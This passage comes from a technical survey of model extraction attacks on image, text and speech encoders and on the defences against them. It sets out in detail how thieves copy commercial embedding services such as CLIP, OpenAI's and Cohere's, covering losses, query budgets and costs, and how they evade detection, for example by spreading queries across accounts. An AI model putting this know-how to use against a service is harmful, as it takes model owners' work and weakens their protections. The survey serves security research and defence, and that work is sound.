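On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the CIFAR10 victim scored 59.63% and its copy 77.04%, which is 129% of the victim's accuracy. Liu and colleagues count this as a success. They suspect the copy did better because house numbers resemble ImageNet, the source of the queries, more than they resemble the victim's training data. But a copy that closely reproduced the victim's vectors would also have done poorly on house numbers. The 17-point gap means that the two encoders compute quite different vectors for these images, so the copy is better at this task but less faithful to the victim.

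Liu and colleagues do not report the average distance between the two encoders' vectors on pictures that neither was trained on, though they had access to both encoders and could have measured it. This direct measure of similarity would matter to an attacker who wants to practice on the copy, for instance by designing pictures that will fool the original.

Liu and colleagues could have tested their copy of CLIP's image encoder even better by using it to classify images without any labelled examples, but they never tried this. CLIP comes with a second encoder, which OpenAI had published, that turns text into vectors of the same kind, and training placed pictures near their captions. A user can therefore write a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for every category, compute the sentences' vectors, and assign each picture to the sentence whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the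 picture's own. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly this way.

This test would be stricter than the four downstream tasks. If all the picture vectors change in a consistent way, a downstream classifier can adapt. But the sentence vectors stay the same, so the pictures may no longer lie near the right sentences.

*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) gives some reason to think a copied encoder could choose the same text labels as the original. It concerns models that turn the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, into vectors that match text. It proves that a copy trained only to minimise squared distances from the victim's vectors inherits the victim's choices among text labels when paired with the same text encoder, and it extends the argument to models built like CLIP. The proof requires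 the copy to match the victim closely on the queries and the queries to cover the space of vectors well. A thief who sends CLIP 113,000 photographs from a collection built around ten kinds of object is unlikely to meet the second condition.

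## Other ways to train a copied encoder, for images, text and speech

StolenEncoder trains the copy to produce a vector for each picture that is close to the one the service returned. An attacker can train on the same vectors in other ways, and in one comparison a better training method helped more than making a hundred times as many queries.

### With and without the projection head

Because SimCLR compares vectors only after they pass through the projection head, an attacker might do better to rebuild the discarded head and compare its outputs. Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on an encoder they had trained on CIFAR10, using 9,000 queries per attack.

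Their simplest attack, direct extraction, ignores the head and trains the copy to return the victim's vector for each picture. A second attack recreates the head. The attacker sends the victim two altered versions of every picture and trains a small network to map the two returned vectors to nearly the same output. The copy then learns to match the victim after the vectors from both models have passed through that network. A third attack uses the output of the victim's real head, which would require a leak, much as filtering a GAN's images requires a leaked discriminator.

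The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each encoder's vectors.

| What the copy learns from | Loss | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (the victim itself) | | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Victim's vectors | soft nearest neighbour | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Victim's vectors | InfoNCE | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Victim's vectors | mean squared error | 75.5% | 64.8% | 58.8% |
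| Victim's vectors | Wasserstein | 63.9% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| Recreated head | SimSiam's method | 59.9% | 52.8% | 56.3% |
| Victim's real head | InfoNCE | 75.6% | 65.0% | 69.8% |

The real head and the plain vectors give almost identical copies when both are used with the InfoNCE loss, so the head does not help a thief, at least with that loss. The 59.9% for the recreated head is harder to interpret because that row also uses a different loss. Dziedzic and colleagues report that recreating the head helped with InfoNCE and hurt with mean squared error. The method also needs two queries per picture, and an owner may notice pairs of nearly identical pictures.

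### Four losses on the same vectors

Mean squared error averages the squared differences between corresponding entries of the victim's and the copy's vectors. InfoNCE, the contrastive loss used in SimCLR, trains the copy's vector for a picture to be more similar to the victim's vector for that picture than to the vectors for other pictures. The soft nearest neighbour loss follows the same idea. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points in one collection must move to turn it into another. If the attack applies it to whole batches, the loss doesn't depend on which vector belongs to which picture, which may be why it did worst.

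The 9,000 queries were pictures from CIFAR10's test set, which holds only 10,000. Unless Dziedzic and colleagues kept the other 1,000 for scoring, most of the pictures used for the CIFAR10 column had already been used to train the copy. A fifth loss in their comparison reached 78.5% on CIFAR10, but it also uses the labels of the queries, so the attacker had the correct labels for those test pictures. The STL10 and SVHN columns don't have this problem.

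They also copied the CIFAR10 victim using only photographs of house numbers, and varied how many the thief sent. These are the accuracies on CIFAR10:

| Queries | Mean squared error | Soft nearest neighbour | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43.4% | 40.0% | 38.6% |
| 5,000 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 60.4% | 59.3% |
| 20,000 | 58.1% | 67.2% | 69.3% |
| 50,000 | 61.6% | 70.9% | 71.8% |

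With few queries, matching each vector separately works at least as well as comparing pictures with one another. Beyond 10,000 queries, mean squared error gains little, while both contrastive losses improve by more than 10 points. An attack that looks weak at one query budget can be the best at another, so comparing methods across papers is risky. The last row is also notable because the queries contained no animals or vehicles, while CIFAR10 contains only animals and vehicles.

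### A larger victim

The harder encoder to copy was a public ResNet-50, trained without labels on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, which outputs 2,048 numbers per image. The attacker queried it with images from the same dataset.

| Loss and queries | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | SVHN | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (the victim itself) | 90.3% | 71.5% | 94.9% | 79.4% | 91.9% |
| InfoNCE, 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 62.1% | 88.5% |
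| InfoNCE, 200,000 | 79.0% | 53.4% | 81.2% | 48.3% | 90.5% |
| InfoNCE, 250,000 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.2% |
| Mean squared error, 200,000 | 56.1% | 22.6% | 47.8% | 55.4% | 87.6% |

Dziedzic and colleagues lead with their result on FashionMNIST, where a copy trained with 200,000 queries, a sixth of the victim's training set, gets 90.5% against the victim's 91.9%. But every copy in the table does well on FashionMNIST, even the one that gets 22.6% on CIFAR100, where the best copy trails the victim by 14 points. On SVHN, accuracy is 62.1% with 50,000 queries, falls to 48.3% with more, then rises to 71.5% when the thief adds another 50,000. Single runs can evidently differ by 10 or 20 points for reasons unrelated to the number of queries.

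The attacker did not need the victim's training images. With 50,000 queries and the InfoNCE loss, an encoder copied using ImageNet test images reached 64.0% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 65.2% using the victim's training images.

### Does a longer output leak more?

Dziedzic and colleagues hypothesized that encoders are easier to copy than classifiers because their output is longer. To test this, they added a classification layer to their CIFAR10 encoder, then compared a copy trained on the resulting labels with one trained on the encoder's vectors. The copy trained on vectors reached 75.5% on CIFAR10, against 66.9% for the copy trained on labels. On SVHN the gap was wider, at 69.6% against 38.1%.

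*Can't Steal?* reports the same pattern with another measure, agreement, which is the share of test pictures that classifiers built on the copy and on the victim put in the same category. When the thief queried the victim with CIFAR10 pictures, agreement was 0.785 from vectors and 0.712 from labels. With pictures of house numbers, it was 0.507 from vectors and 0.192 from labels.

These experiments measured the advantage of vectors over labels, but it is an inference that the advantage comes from the vector's length. Vectors may instead work better because they keep information that labels discard. A classifier of animals and vehicles has to call a house number a frog or a lorry, which gives the thief almost no information, while the vector still contains information about the image's colours and strokes. Scores for all ten categories also lose information, because the classifier computes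 them from ten weighted sums of the vector's 512 entries, and any feature that doesn't help to separate the categories drops out. Both explanations predict that vectors beat labels. Copying equally useful encoders that output 64, 128 or 512 numbers could distinguish them.

The distinction hardly matters to an owner choosing between selling labels and selling vectors, but it does matter to one who hopes that shorter vectors will make theft harder.

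### Pushing apart the vectors of different pictures

Sha, He and colleagues, who wrote *Can't Steal?*, start from the observation that ordinary matching treats each picture in isolation. Their attack, Cont-Steal, also uses the relations between pictures. For each picture $x_i$ in a batch of $N$, the attacker makes two altered versions, $x_i^s$ for the copy and $x_i^t$ for the victim. The loss for that picture is

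$$\ell(i) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_c(x_i^s), f_v(x_i^t))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_c(x_i^s), f_v(x_k^t))/\tau\big) + \sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_c(x_i^s), f_c(x_k^s))/\tau\big)}$$

with cosine similarity and a temperature $\tau$ as in SimCLR. The numerator rewards the copy for placing its vector near the victim's vector of the same picture. The denominator penalises it for coming near the victim's vectors of other pictures, and near its own vectors of other pictures. With their batches of 128, each picture has one right partner and 254 wrong ones.

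The gains over plain matching were large when the thief's pictures differed from the victim's training pictures. For a SimCLR victim trained on CIFAR10, with STL10 used for both the queries and the downstream task, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 71.4%. For a victim trained with MoCo, agreement on CIFAR10 rose from 0.479 to 0.841. When the thief had the victim's training pictures, agreement for the SimCLR victim rose by only 0.055.

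Agreement of 0.841 is better evidence that the copy resembles the original than a similar accuracy would be, because agreement compares the two models' answers image by image. But it isn't quite independent of accuracy. Across the experiments in *Can't Steal?*, accuracy was close to 0.94 times agreement, so the two mostly rise and fall together.

A perfect copy would not minimise this objective, a flaw it shares with StolenEncoder's. Suppose the copy equals the victim, and the victim gives two photographs of dogs nearly the same vector. The copy could lower its loss by moving its two vectors slightly apart. This would barely reduce each one's similarity to the victim's vector for the same photograph, but it would reduce the penalty for resembling the vector for the other photograph. The loss therefore pushes the copy to spread its vectors out somewhat more than the victim does.

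This spreading probably does little harm if the victim was trained with the same kind of contrastive method, which also spreads vectors out. It matters more for CLIP. Wu and colleagues plotted vectors from CLIP's image encoder and Google's ImageNet encoder, and found that CLIP's were less evenly spread. So when they attacked CLIP, they gave the loss terms that match the copy to the victim 20 times the weight of the term that pushes pictures apart.

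*Can't Steal?* estimates that stealing the encoder costs $11.83, compared with $58.68 to train the victim, a small ResNet-18, from scratch. The $11.83 includes $10 for 10,000 queries, at $1 per 1,000, and the rest is for the graphics card. But Wu and colleagues describe Cont-Steal as sending a newly altered version of every picture in every epoch. If so, 10,000 pictures and 100 epochs would take a million queries and cost $1,000, about 17 times the price of training the victim. The estimate seems to count pictures instead of queries.

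### Averaging the victim's answers

Wu and colleagues keep the idea of pushing pictures apart but buy far fewer vectors. Before training, their attacker makes $n$ altered and cropped versions of each picture, $a_1(x)$ to $a_n(x)$, queries the victim with all of them and stores only the average:

$$p_x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} f_v\big(a_c(x)\big)$$

They call this average a prototype and set $n$ to 10, because more versions did not help when the thief had 2,500 pictures. This takes $10 \times 2{,}500 = 25{,}000$ queries, a tenth of what Cont-Steal needs over 100 epochs.

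Some algebra shows why the average can stand in for the separate answers. For any vector $u$ that the copy might return,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\lVert u - f_v(a_c(x))\rVert^2 = \lVert u - p_x\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\lVert f_v(a_c(x)) - p_x\rVert^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on $u$, so under squared error, matching the average is equivalent to matching all $n$ answers at once. As in StolenEncoder, the copy learns to give every version of a picture the same vector, but that vector is now the average of the victim's answers instead of one of them.

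The loss has two parts. The discriminating part resembles Cont-Steal's, with prototypes in place of the victim's individual vectors. The aligning part, for each picture, is

$$\log\big(\text{mean squared distance to } p_x\big) - \log\big(\text{mean cosine similarity to } p_x\big)$$

where the program first rescales the similarity to lie between 0 and 1. The logarithms make small errors count for more. An increase in squared error from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.12 to the loss, and an increase from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.29.

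### The same 2,500 pictures under four methods

Most published figures for these attacks can't be compared directly, because the victims, images and networks differ. Wu and colleagues re-ran the attacks, using the same CIFAR10 victim and the same 2,500 images for every method. The table gives each copy's accuracy as a share of the victim's.

| Method | Queries | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Traffic signs | Average of seven tasks |
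|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 2,500 | 63.4% | 45.4% | 20.3% | 64.0% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.0% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 82.1% |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 80.4% | 73.9% | 95.6% | 88.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, one unaltered version | 2,500 | 83.8% | 77.5% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, ten altered versions | 25,000 | 85.9% | 83.1% | 101.6% | 93.7% |

The three attacks that used 2,500 queries obtained the same vectors for the same pictures, so their averages, which range from 64% to 90%, differ only because of what the thief did with the vectors afterwards. Cont-Steal obtained a hundred times as many vectors and scored slightly below the best of the three. These results again come from researchers presenting their own method, which takes the longest to train because the copy processes five altered versions of each picture per epoch. To make up for this, they trained the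 rival methods for 300 epochs instead of 100, and their own method still led on CIFAR10.

The new loss improves accuracy only slightly over plain cosine similarity. Wu and colleagues trained copies on the same prototypes with different losses and averaged the accuracy over the seven tasks. Their full loss gave 73.3%, plain cosine similarity 72.5%, and mean squared error 61.0%. The discriminating part of the loss alone gave 72.2% and the aligning part alone 72.6%. These two parts differed more on individual tasks. On traffic signs, the discriminating part reached 65.8% and the aligning part 56.0%, while on house numbers the aligning part was ahead, by 76.7% to 71.2%.

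It is also doubtful whether sending ten versions of each picture is the best use of the queries. With 2,500 queries, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 was 76.4% from 2,500 pictures sent once, 71.4% from 1,250 pictures sent in two versions, and 65.4% from 500 pictures sent in five. The copy learns more from new pictures than from further versions of the same ones. For 25,000 queries, Wu and colleagues' table compares their method on 2,500 pictures in ten versions (78.5%) with StolenEncoder on 25,000 pictures (76.2%), but omits their own method on 25,000 pictures sent once. Since unlabelled photographs are free to download, prototypes mainly help a thief who can't get more of them.

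Wu and colleagues copied the same two large encoders as Liu and colleagues, using 40,000 pictures for Google's encoder and 60,000 for CLIP. On four easy tasks, the copies kept between 94% and 99% of the accuracy of Google's encoder and between 81% and 97% of CLIP's. Wu and colleagues describe 40,000 pictures as 3.07% of ImageNet, but the thief would send ten versions of each picture. That makes 400,000 queries for Google's encoder and 600,000 for CLIP, and the CLIP queries would cost $1,920 at the price that Clarifai charged Liu and colleagues.

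### Text encoders sold by OpenAI and Cohere

Companies sell feature vectors from text encoders more openly than those from other encoders, mainly for search. A search program stores a vector for each document and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to the vector of the user's question.

*Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, a 2023 workshop paper that also proposes a watermark, reports copying sentence encoders with up to 40 times fewer queries than the victim had training examples. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), Tamber, Xian and Lin object that the paper assumes the thief knows the victim's architecture and training data, and that it tests the copies on an old and easy set of tasks.

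Tamber and colleagues copied two commercial encoders whose design is secret, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They bought vectors for about 8.7 million texts, both passages from web pages and questions typed into a search engine. They estimate the cost at $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. That is about one cent per 1,000 queries, some 300 times cheaper than Clarifai's image vectors, so someone stealing a text encoder has little reason to limit the number of queries.

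The copy started from BERT, the public text encoder, with a final linear layer to match the dimension of the victim's vectors. The loss was plain cosine distance. The choice between cosine and Euclidean distance hardly matters for these services, because they return every vector at length one, and for two such vectors $\lVert t - s\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(t,s)$.

The scores below rate search results from 0 to 100, with most weight on the top of the list. "Familiar" scores come from searching the collection of web passages that supplied the queries. The 17 other collections cover subjects such as medicine, finance and news.

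| Who computes the vectors | Familiar tests | 17 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere computes all | 71.1 | 52.8 |
| Copy computes questions, Cohere documents | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Copy computes all | 71.8 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI computes all | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| Copy computes questions, OpenAI documents | 69.1 | 47.4 |
| Copy computes all | 68.8 | 46.7 |

On text like their training data, the copies match Cohere's model and come within 3 points of OpenAI's. On other text they score 5 or 6 points below the originals, and much further below on some tests. For example, the copy of Cohere's model scored 70.7 at checking factual claims against Wikipedia, while the original scored 89.0. Training on questions and passages from one source thus teaches the copy how the victim treats that kind of text, but even 8.7 million of them don't make up for the lack of other kinds.

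The mixed rows are the most informative, because search works only if the copy's vector for a question lies close to the victim's vectors for the right documents. There is no classifier trained on the vectors that could correct a consistent distortion. The copy of Cohere's model loses less than one point on this test. A customer who has bought vectors for a large archive could therefore use the copy for every later question and stop paying Cohere to encode them.

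These results also bear on the hypothesis about long vectors, since vectors three times as long brought no visible advantage. Tamber and colleagues collected vectors for the same texts from OpenAI's model, whose vectors hold 3,072 numbers, and Cohere's, whose vectors hold 1,024. The copy of OpenAI's model was no closer to its victim than the copy of Cohere's was, and in the mixed test it was clearly further away. The researchers suspect that Cohere's model is a variant of BERT, which would make it easier for a BERT to imitate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vector length.

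For ordinary search, a thief who spent $156 copying the OpenAI and Cohere encoders probably ended up with something worse than honest training can produce. Tamber and colleagues mention a model that Merrick and colleagues built from the smaller version of BERT, without copying a commercial service. It scored 55.1 on a standard set of search tests, against 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's. The copies are useful mainly for working with vectors that someone has already bought, or for studying how to make a page rank highly in a search engine that uses the original.

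### Speech encoders

A speech encoder returns a vector for each short slice of a recording, so a few minutes of audio yield thousands of vectors. In *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2022) copied two public speech encoders, HuBERT and WavLM, as stand-ins for services they expected companies to offer.

In the attack by Hsu and colleagues, the thief first trains a small encoder without labels on 960 hours of audiobooks. It then chooses some of the recordings, queries the victim with them, and continues training on the vectors that come back. The loss adds the absolute differences between the two encoders' vectors to a term for the angle between them, for each slice of a recording. Hsu and colleagues use vectors from three layers of the victim's network. They assume that the service returns vectors from several layers, which is more than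 the image and text services above return.

The thief can make only a limited number of queries, so they choose which recordings to send. Picking those on which the thief's own small encoder had the highest training loss worked best overall on the first three tasks below. The table shows the results against WavLM, which was trained on 94,000 hours of speech.

| Encoder | Spotting keywords | Recognising intent | Recognising emotion | Error in telling who spoke when |
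|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's encoder before any query | 92.4% | 77.9% | 57.7% | 7.9% |
| After 6 minutes of queries | 93.7% | 82.9% | 59.9% | 9.0% |
| After 1 hour | 94.7% | 90.1% | 61.8% | 7.7% |
| After 10 hours | 95.5% | 92.3% | 63.7% | 7.2% |
| With no limit on queries | 96.3% | 95.7% | 64.0% | 6.7% |
| WavLM itself | 97.4% | 99.0% | 68.7% | 3.5% |

The first row is the comparison that the attack on Clarifai lacked. For spotting keywords, the thief's encoder was within 5 points of WavLM before stealing anything. Stealing helped with recognising intent, where ten hours of queries closed about two thirds of a 21-point gap. For telling speakers apart, six minutes of queries made the encoder worse, and even unlimited queries left it with nearly twice WavLM's error. The copy had 2 transformer layers and WavLM had 12, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

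Choosing the recordings helped most when there were few. It raised accuracy on intent classification from 78.3% to 82.9% with six minutes of queries, and from 91.5% to 92.3% with ten hours. The advantage disappeared when the thief drew its queries from newspaper readings or Chinese speech instead of the audiobooks its own encoder had trained on.

### Encoders hidden inside vision-language models

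Research on encoders that return vectors has continued. *BESA* (2025), for example, is about copying encoders whose owners distort the vectors they return. But many image encoders are now part of vision-language models such as GPT-4o and Claude, which answer questions about pictures. The encoder turns the picture into vectors, a language model processes them, and the customer receives only text. The attacks above can't be used on these encoders because they all need the vectors.

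Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, show that text answers still reveal something about the hidden encoder. These encoders cut a picture into small squares, called patches, and turn each into a vector. Hu and colleagues found that the models' accuracy on a simple visual task drops at regular intervals as the dimensions of the test picture change, because details on the borders between patches are hard to detect. From these drops they inferred the patch size and whether the service first resizes every picture to a fixed size. The method gave the right answers for open models, whose settings are public. For the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic the answers are inferences, though the statistical evidence for them is strong.

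A thief learns a few settings this way, not the encoder's weights or vectors, and those settings are not enough to build a copy. They are more useful to someone designing pictures to mislead a particular model. Hu and colleagues note that their method may fail if a service resizes pictures in varying ways, and that owners can protect the settings by randomly varying the processing.

A 2024 attack by Carlini and others recovered similar numbers from language models. According to Tamber and colleagues, it used targeted queries to extract one layer of a language model's weights and to find the length of the internal vectors in OpenAI's models. Its inventors saw no immediate practical use for it.

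To copy the hidden encoder, an attacker would have to train a whole vision-language model on pictures and written answers to questions about them. This resembles copying a classifier from its labels, although a paragraph about a picture contains far more information than a label. Each answer covers only what was asked and omits most of the information in the encoder's vectors, so the attacker would need many questions per picture to recover as much as a single vector contains.

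## Query limits and altered outputs as defences

A company that sells images or feature vectors has to send customers something they can use, and a thief can train a copy on the same outputs. An honest customer's downstream classifier and a thief's copy learn from the same vectors, so altering the vectors to spoil the copy usually spoils the classifier too. To stop a theft while the service is running, the owner has to find a difference between thieves and customers, such as how much they buy or how varied their pictures are.

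### Limiting what a customer can buy

Hu and Pang see a limit on queries as the only defence against a thief who wants images like the victim's, because the thief can always train on whatever images it has. Their results suggest that a limit would help protect face generators, since an SNGAN copy trained on 10,000 images stayed at a distance of more than 10 from its victim. Most customers would hardly notice the limit, since few need 50,000 generated faces. But a thief can get around a per-account limit by opening five accounts and taking 10,000 images from each. A limit also doesn't stop a thief from training on images that the owner has already published.

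For other models, a limit low enough to prevent copying would be too low for honest customers. Mi and colleagues copied commercial cartoon filters with 2,000 queries each, and Spingarn and Michaeli copied microscope-image software from a single example. The problem is worse for encoders. Liu and colleagues copied Clarifai's encoder with 5,000 pictures, while a customer building one traffic-sign classifier sends 51,839, about ten times as many.

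### Altering a generator's images

Hu and Pang also propose measures to make a copied generator's output less like the owner's training photographs. An ordinary batch of generated images represents those photographs fairly well because the latent codes used to make it follow the same distribution as in training. The owner can distort either the codes or the images.

With linear interpolation, the service replaces the $n$ codes a customer sends with new ones. It picks two of the customer's codes at random, makes 9 new codes along the line between them, and repeats this until it has $n$ new codes. A request for 50,000 images then uses only 5,556 pairs, and the nine images from each pair look alike. Hu and Pang argue that this should make a copy of the generator worse because the images are more similar to one another and the interpolated codes don't follow the distribution on which the generator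 trained.

The second reason is weak for the PGGAN they tested. The average of two Gaussian codes is shorter than a typical code, but PGGAN's rescaling removes that difference, and the average's direction is as random as any other code's. Each image on its own is therefore an ordinary sample, and only the grouping is unusual. A thief who buys enough groups should end up with nearly the same collection as before.

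Semantic interpolation moves the codes in directions that change something a person would notice, such as a smile. The owner trains a network to score generated faces for an attribute, then labels the highest-scoring codes positive and the lowest-scoring negative. A linear classifier trained on these codes finds a plane separating the two groups. Moving a code at right angles to this plane makes the same face smile more or less. Hu and Pang did this for 12 attributes, including age, glasses, hats and baldness, so a customer receives sets of variations on a face instead of unrelated faces. They could use the labels that come with the CelebA photographs, but an owner whose pictures have no labels would have to make some.

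The measures that alter finished images are simpler. Hu and Pang tried random noise, a slight blur, JPEG compression at quality 85, and an adversarial change calculated to make an image classifier label every face a goldfish. The noise had a variance of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a standard deviation of about 8 brightness levels out of 255. The blur was weak, and by calculation each pixel kept about 85% of its own value.

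With each of the six measures, the copies were worse than copies trained on the same number of unaltered images. As the number of queries grew, random noise and semantic interpolation kept their effect, while linear interpolation, blur, compression and the goldfish change lost some of theirs. The results were similar for PGGAN and SNGAN copies, but the only victim was a PGGAN trained on faces. Linear interpolation would be expected to lose effect if it only changes the grouping. Semantic interpolation may last longer because it also changes the mixture, for instance by producing more bald men and hats than the training photographs contain, and further queries repeat that bias.

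Random noise worked best, but Hu and Pang think a thief may be able to remove it. Removing independent noise of one fixed strength is the standard task for denoising programs. The copies' higher FIDs may also overstate the protection. A GAN trained on grainy faces learns to reproduce the grain, which raises its FID even if the underlying faces are as good as before, and the thief could clean the copy's images afterwards.

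Honest customers get the same grainy or repetitive images as the thief, and Hu and Pang leave it to the owner to balance picture quality against security. Interpolation also gives a customer who sends one code the image for a different one. Neither kind of interpolation suits a service that translates pictures, because its customers send a picture instead of a code.

### Altering feature vectors

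Liu and colleagues tested three ways of altering an encoder's output vectors to defend against the StolenEncoder attack, using victim encoders trained on STL10, Food101 and CIFAR10. Both the customer and the thief received the altered vectors. The customer trained and tested a traffic-sign classifier on them. The thief used them to train a copy of the encoder in the usual way, then built the same kind of classifier on the copy. The table gives the accuracies on traffic signs in per cent.

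| What the service returns | STL10: customer | STL10: copy | Food101: customer | Food101: copy | CIFAR10: customer | CIFAR10: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered vectors | 74.97 | 74.57 | 79.69 | 78.12 | 80.67 | 79.43 |
| Only the 50 largest of 512 numbers | 67.93 | 72.68 | 69.35 | 77.14 | 72.57 | 74.48 |
| Only the 10 largest | 48.67 | 63.44 | 47.40 | 61.30 | 56.59 | 61.39 |
| Rounded to two decimals | 74.62 | 75.69 | 79.28 | 78.08 | 80.50 | 79.08 |
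| Rounded to one decimal | 66.25 | 75.10 | 70.13 | 78.73 | 72.87 | 77.05 |
| Poisoned, change of length 1 at most | 73.37 | 75.19 | 78.13 | 75.07 | 80.73 | 74.14 |
| Poisoned, 3 at most | 73.59 | 73.70 | 74.11 | 72.79 | 82.43 | 71.12 |
| Poisoned, 5 at most | 67.51 | 71.19 | 73.49 | 71.70 | 80.44 | 72.85 |
| Poisoned, 10 at most | 48.28 | 53.41 | 48.14 | 51.68 | 66.91 | 57.56 |

The first measure keeps the numbers furthest from zero in each vector and sets the rest to zero. It hurts the customer more than the thief until so few numbers remain that the vectors are nearly useless to both.

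Rounding the output vectors is worse than no defence. With one decimal, the customer's accuracy on the STL10 encoder drops to 66.25%, while the copy scores 75.10%, slightly more than it did on unaltered vectors. Liu and colleagues describe both accuracies as insensitive to the number of decimals, which is true of the copy, but the customer loses between 8 and 10 points at one decimal. The copy probably keeps its accuracy because training averages over many pictures. Rounding raises values about as often as it lowers them, so a network that learns to predict rounded vectors ends up predicting something close to the originals. The customer's classifier has to use each rounded vector individually, without this averaging.

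Poisoning adds a change $\delta$ to each vector, chosen to make the copy's training loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(f_v(x)+\delta,\, f_c(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_v(x)+\delta,\, f_c(a(x))\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$$

The owner doesn't have the thief's copy $f_c$, so it trains a stand-in $f'$. If only the first term counted and $d$ were Euclidean distance, the best change would be

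$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{f_v(x)-f'(x)}{\lVert f_v(x)-f'(x)\rVert}$$

which pushes the returned vector further away from the stand-in's output, in the direction of the stand-in's existing error.

Liu and colleagues conclude that poisoning harms the copy only by harming the original. Their figures support this for the STL10 and Food101 encoders but not for the CIFAR10 encoder. With a limit of 3 on the change to the CIFAR10 encoder's outputs, the copy's accuracy falls from 79.43% to 71.12%, while the customer's rises from 80.67% to 82.43%. Limits of 1 and 5 also lower the copy's accuracy by 5 to 7 points and barely lower the customer's. An encoder that the thief trained on the same number of pictures without using the victim's encoder reached 71.40%, so at a limit of 3 the theft gained nothing.

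The test used one downstream task and apparently one run per setting, so a difference of a couple of points may be chance, but the 11-point gap between customer and copy is probably real. It is unclear why only the CIFAR10 encoder shows this gap. In another version of the test, the owner may change each number in the vector by at most 0.05. The CIFAR10 copy then loses 23 points and the customer loses 10, which few customers would accept.

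The test also favoured the owner. Liu and colleagues assumed a defender who trained the stand-in with exactly the thief's settings, including the distance, the alterations and the weight $\lambda$. A real owner would have to guess these, and a thief could pick others. The thief in their test also did not adapt to the defence.

Adding random noise to the outputs doesn't require a stand-in. Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on vectors, and it reduced the copy's performance by up to 10% and that of honest customers by about 1 to 2%. They don't present it as a solution, because the right amount of noise depends on what the customer and the thief are each training, and their thief did not adapt either.

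### Defences built for classifiers

Owners of classifiers have more elaborate defences, and Dziedzic and colleagues explain why these transfer badly to encoders. Prediction poisoning alters a classifier's scores to mislead a thief's training while keeping the answers good for customers. A classifier's owner knows what a good answer is, but an encoder's owner would need stand-ins for the thief's copy and the customer's downstream classifier, and would have to work out how each responds to every change in a vector. The owner would also need labels for the customer's task, which customers don't send. Since customers may have different tasks, the owner would have to ask them to declare a task in advance or protect the vectors for many possible tasks at once.

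Detecting attacks is similarly difficult. Programs such as PRADA look for signs of an attack in the distribution of a user's queries, but a service that sells vectors for any purpose has to accept almost any picture. Dziedzic and colleagues note that PRADA does not catch attacks that use only natural images, and natural images are enough to steal an encoder.

They did find a way to catch thieves who send several altered versions of one picture. The service stores the vector it computes for each query and checks whether a new query's vector is nearly identical to an earlier one. The comparison works better after the vectors pass through the projection head, because the head was trained to ignore alterations. This could expose the attack that recreates the head, as well as Cont-Steal and the ten-version attack by Wu and colleagues. But StolenEncoder sends each picture only once, and the attack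 by Wu and colleagues can do the same. If the thief sends the versions from different accounts, the service has to compare queries across all accounts.

Proof of work requires computing time for each query. Before reading an answer, the user has to find a string that, when added to a given text, produces a hash (a kind of numerical fingerprint) beginning with a required number of zeros. The only way to find one is by trial and error, and each further binary zero doubles the average number of attempts. In the version for classifiers, users get harder puzzles if their queries reveal more about the model than a normal customer's would. The service estimates this from the probabilities that the classifier assigns, or from how a group of models trained on the owner's data vote on the query. An encoder returns no probabilities and has no typical customer, so Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that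 the owner can't set the difficulty with any precision.

The remaining option, a small puzzle of equal difficulty for everyone, would mainly burden customers. If each query required a one-second puzzle, the thief with 5,000 queries would spend 83 minutes solving puzzles and the traffic-sign customer more than 14 hours.

### B4B and the variety of a customer's pictures

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, by Dubiński, Pawlak, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), describes a defence that measures how much of the space of possible vectors each account has covered and adds more noise to the account's vectors as that share grows. A customer with one task sends pictures of one kind, whose vectors occupy a small part of the space, while a thief who wants the whole encoder has to sample much more of it.

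Locality-sensitive hashing measures coverage by sorting vectors into buckets so that similar vectors tend to land in the same one. In its usual form with random projections, the program chooses 12 random directions and records whether the vector points towards or away from each. This gives $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ buckets, and an account's coverage $E$ is the share of buckets that its vectors have reached. ImageNet photographs filled all the buckets after about 50,000 queries when there were 256, but never filled more than 40% when there were 16,384. With 4,096 buckets, images from customers' tasks such as CIFAR10 or house numbers stayed below 30% coverage after 50,000 queries, while ImageNet photographs reached about 80% after 100,000.

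Coverage then sets the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the random noise:

$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,E/\beta} - 1\right)$$

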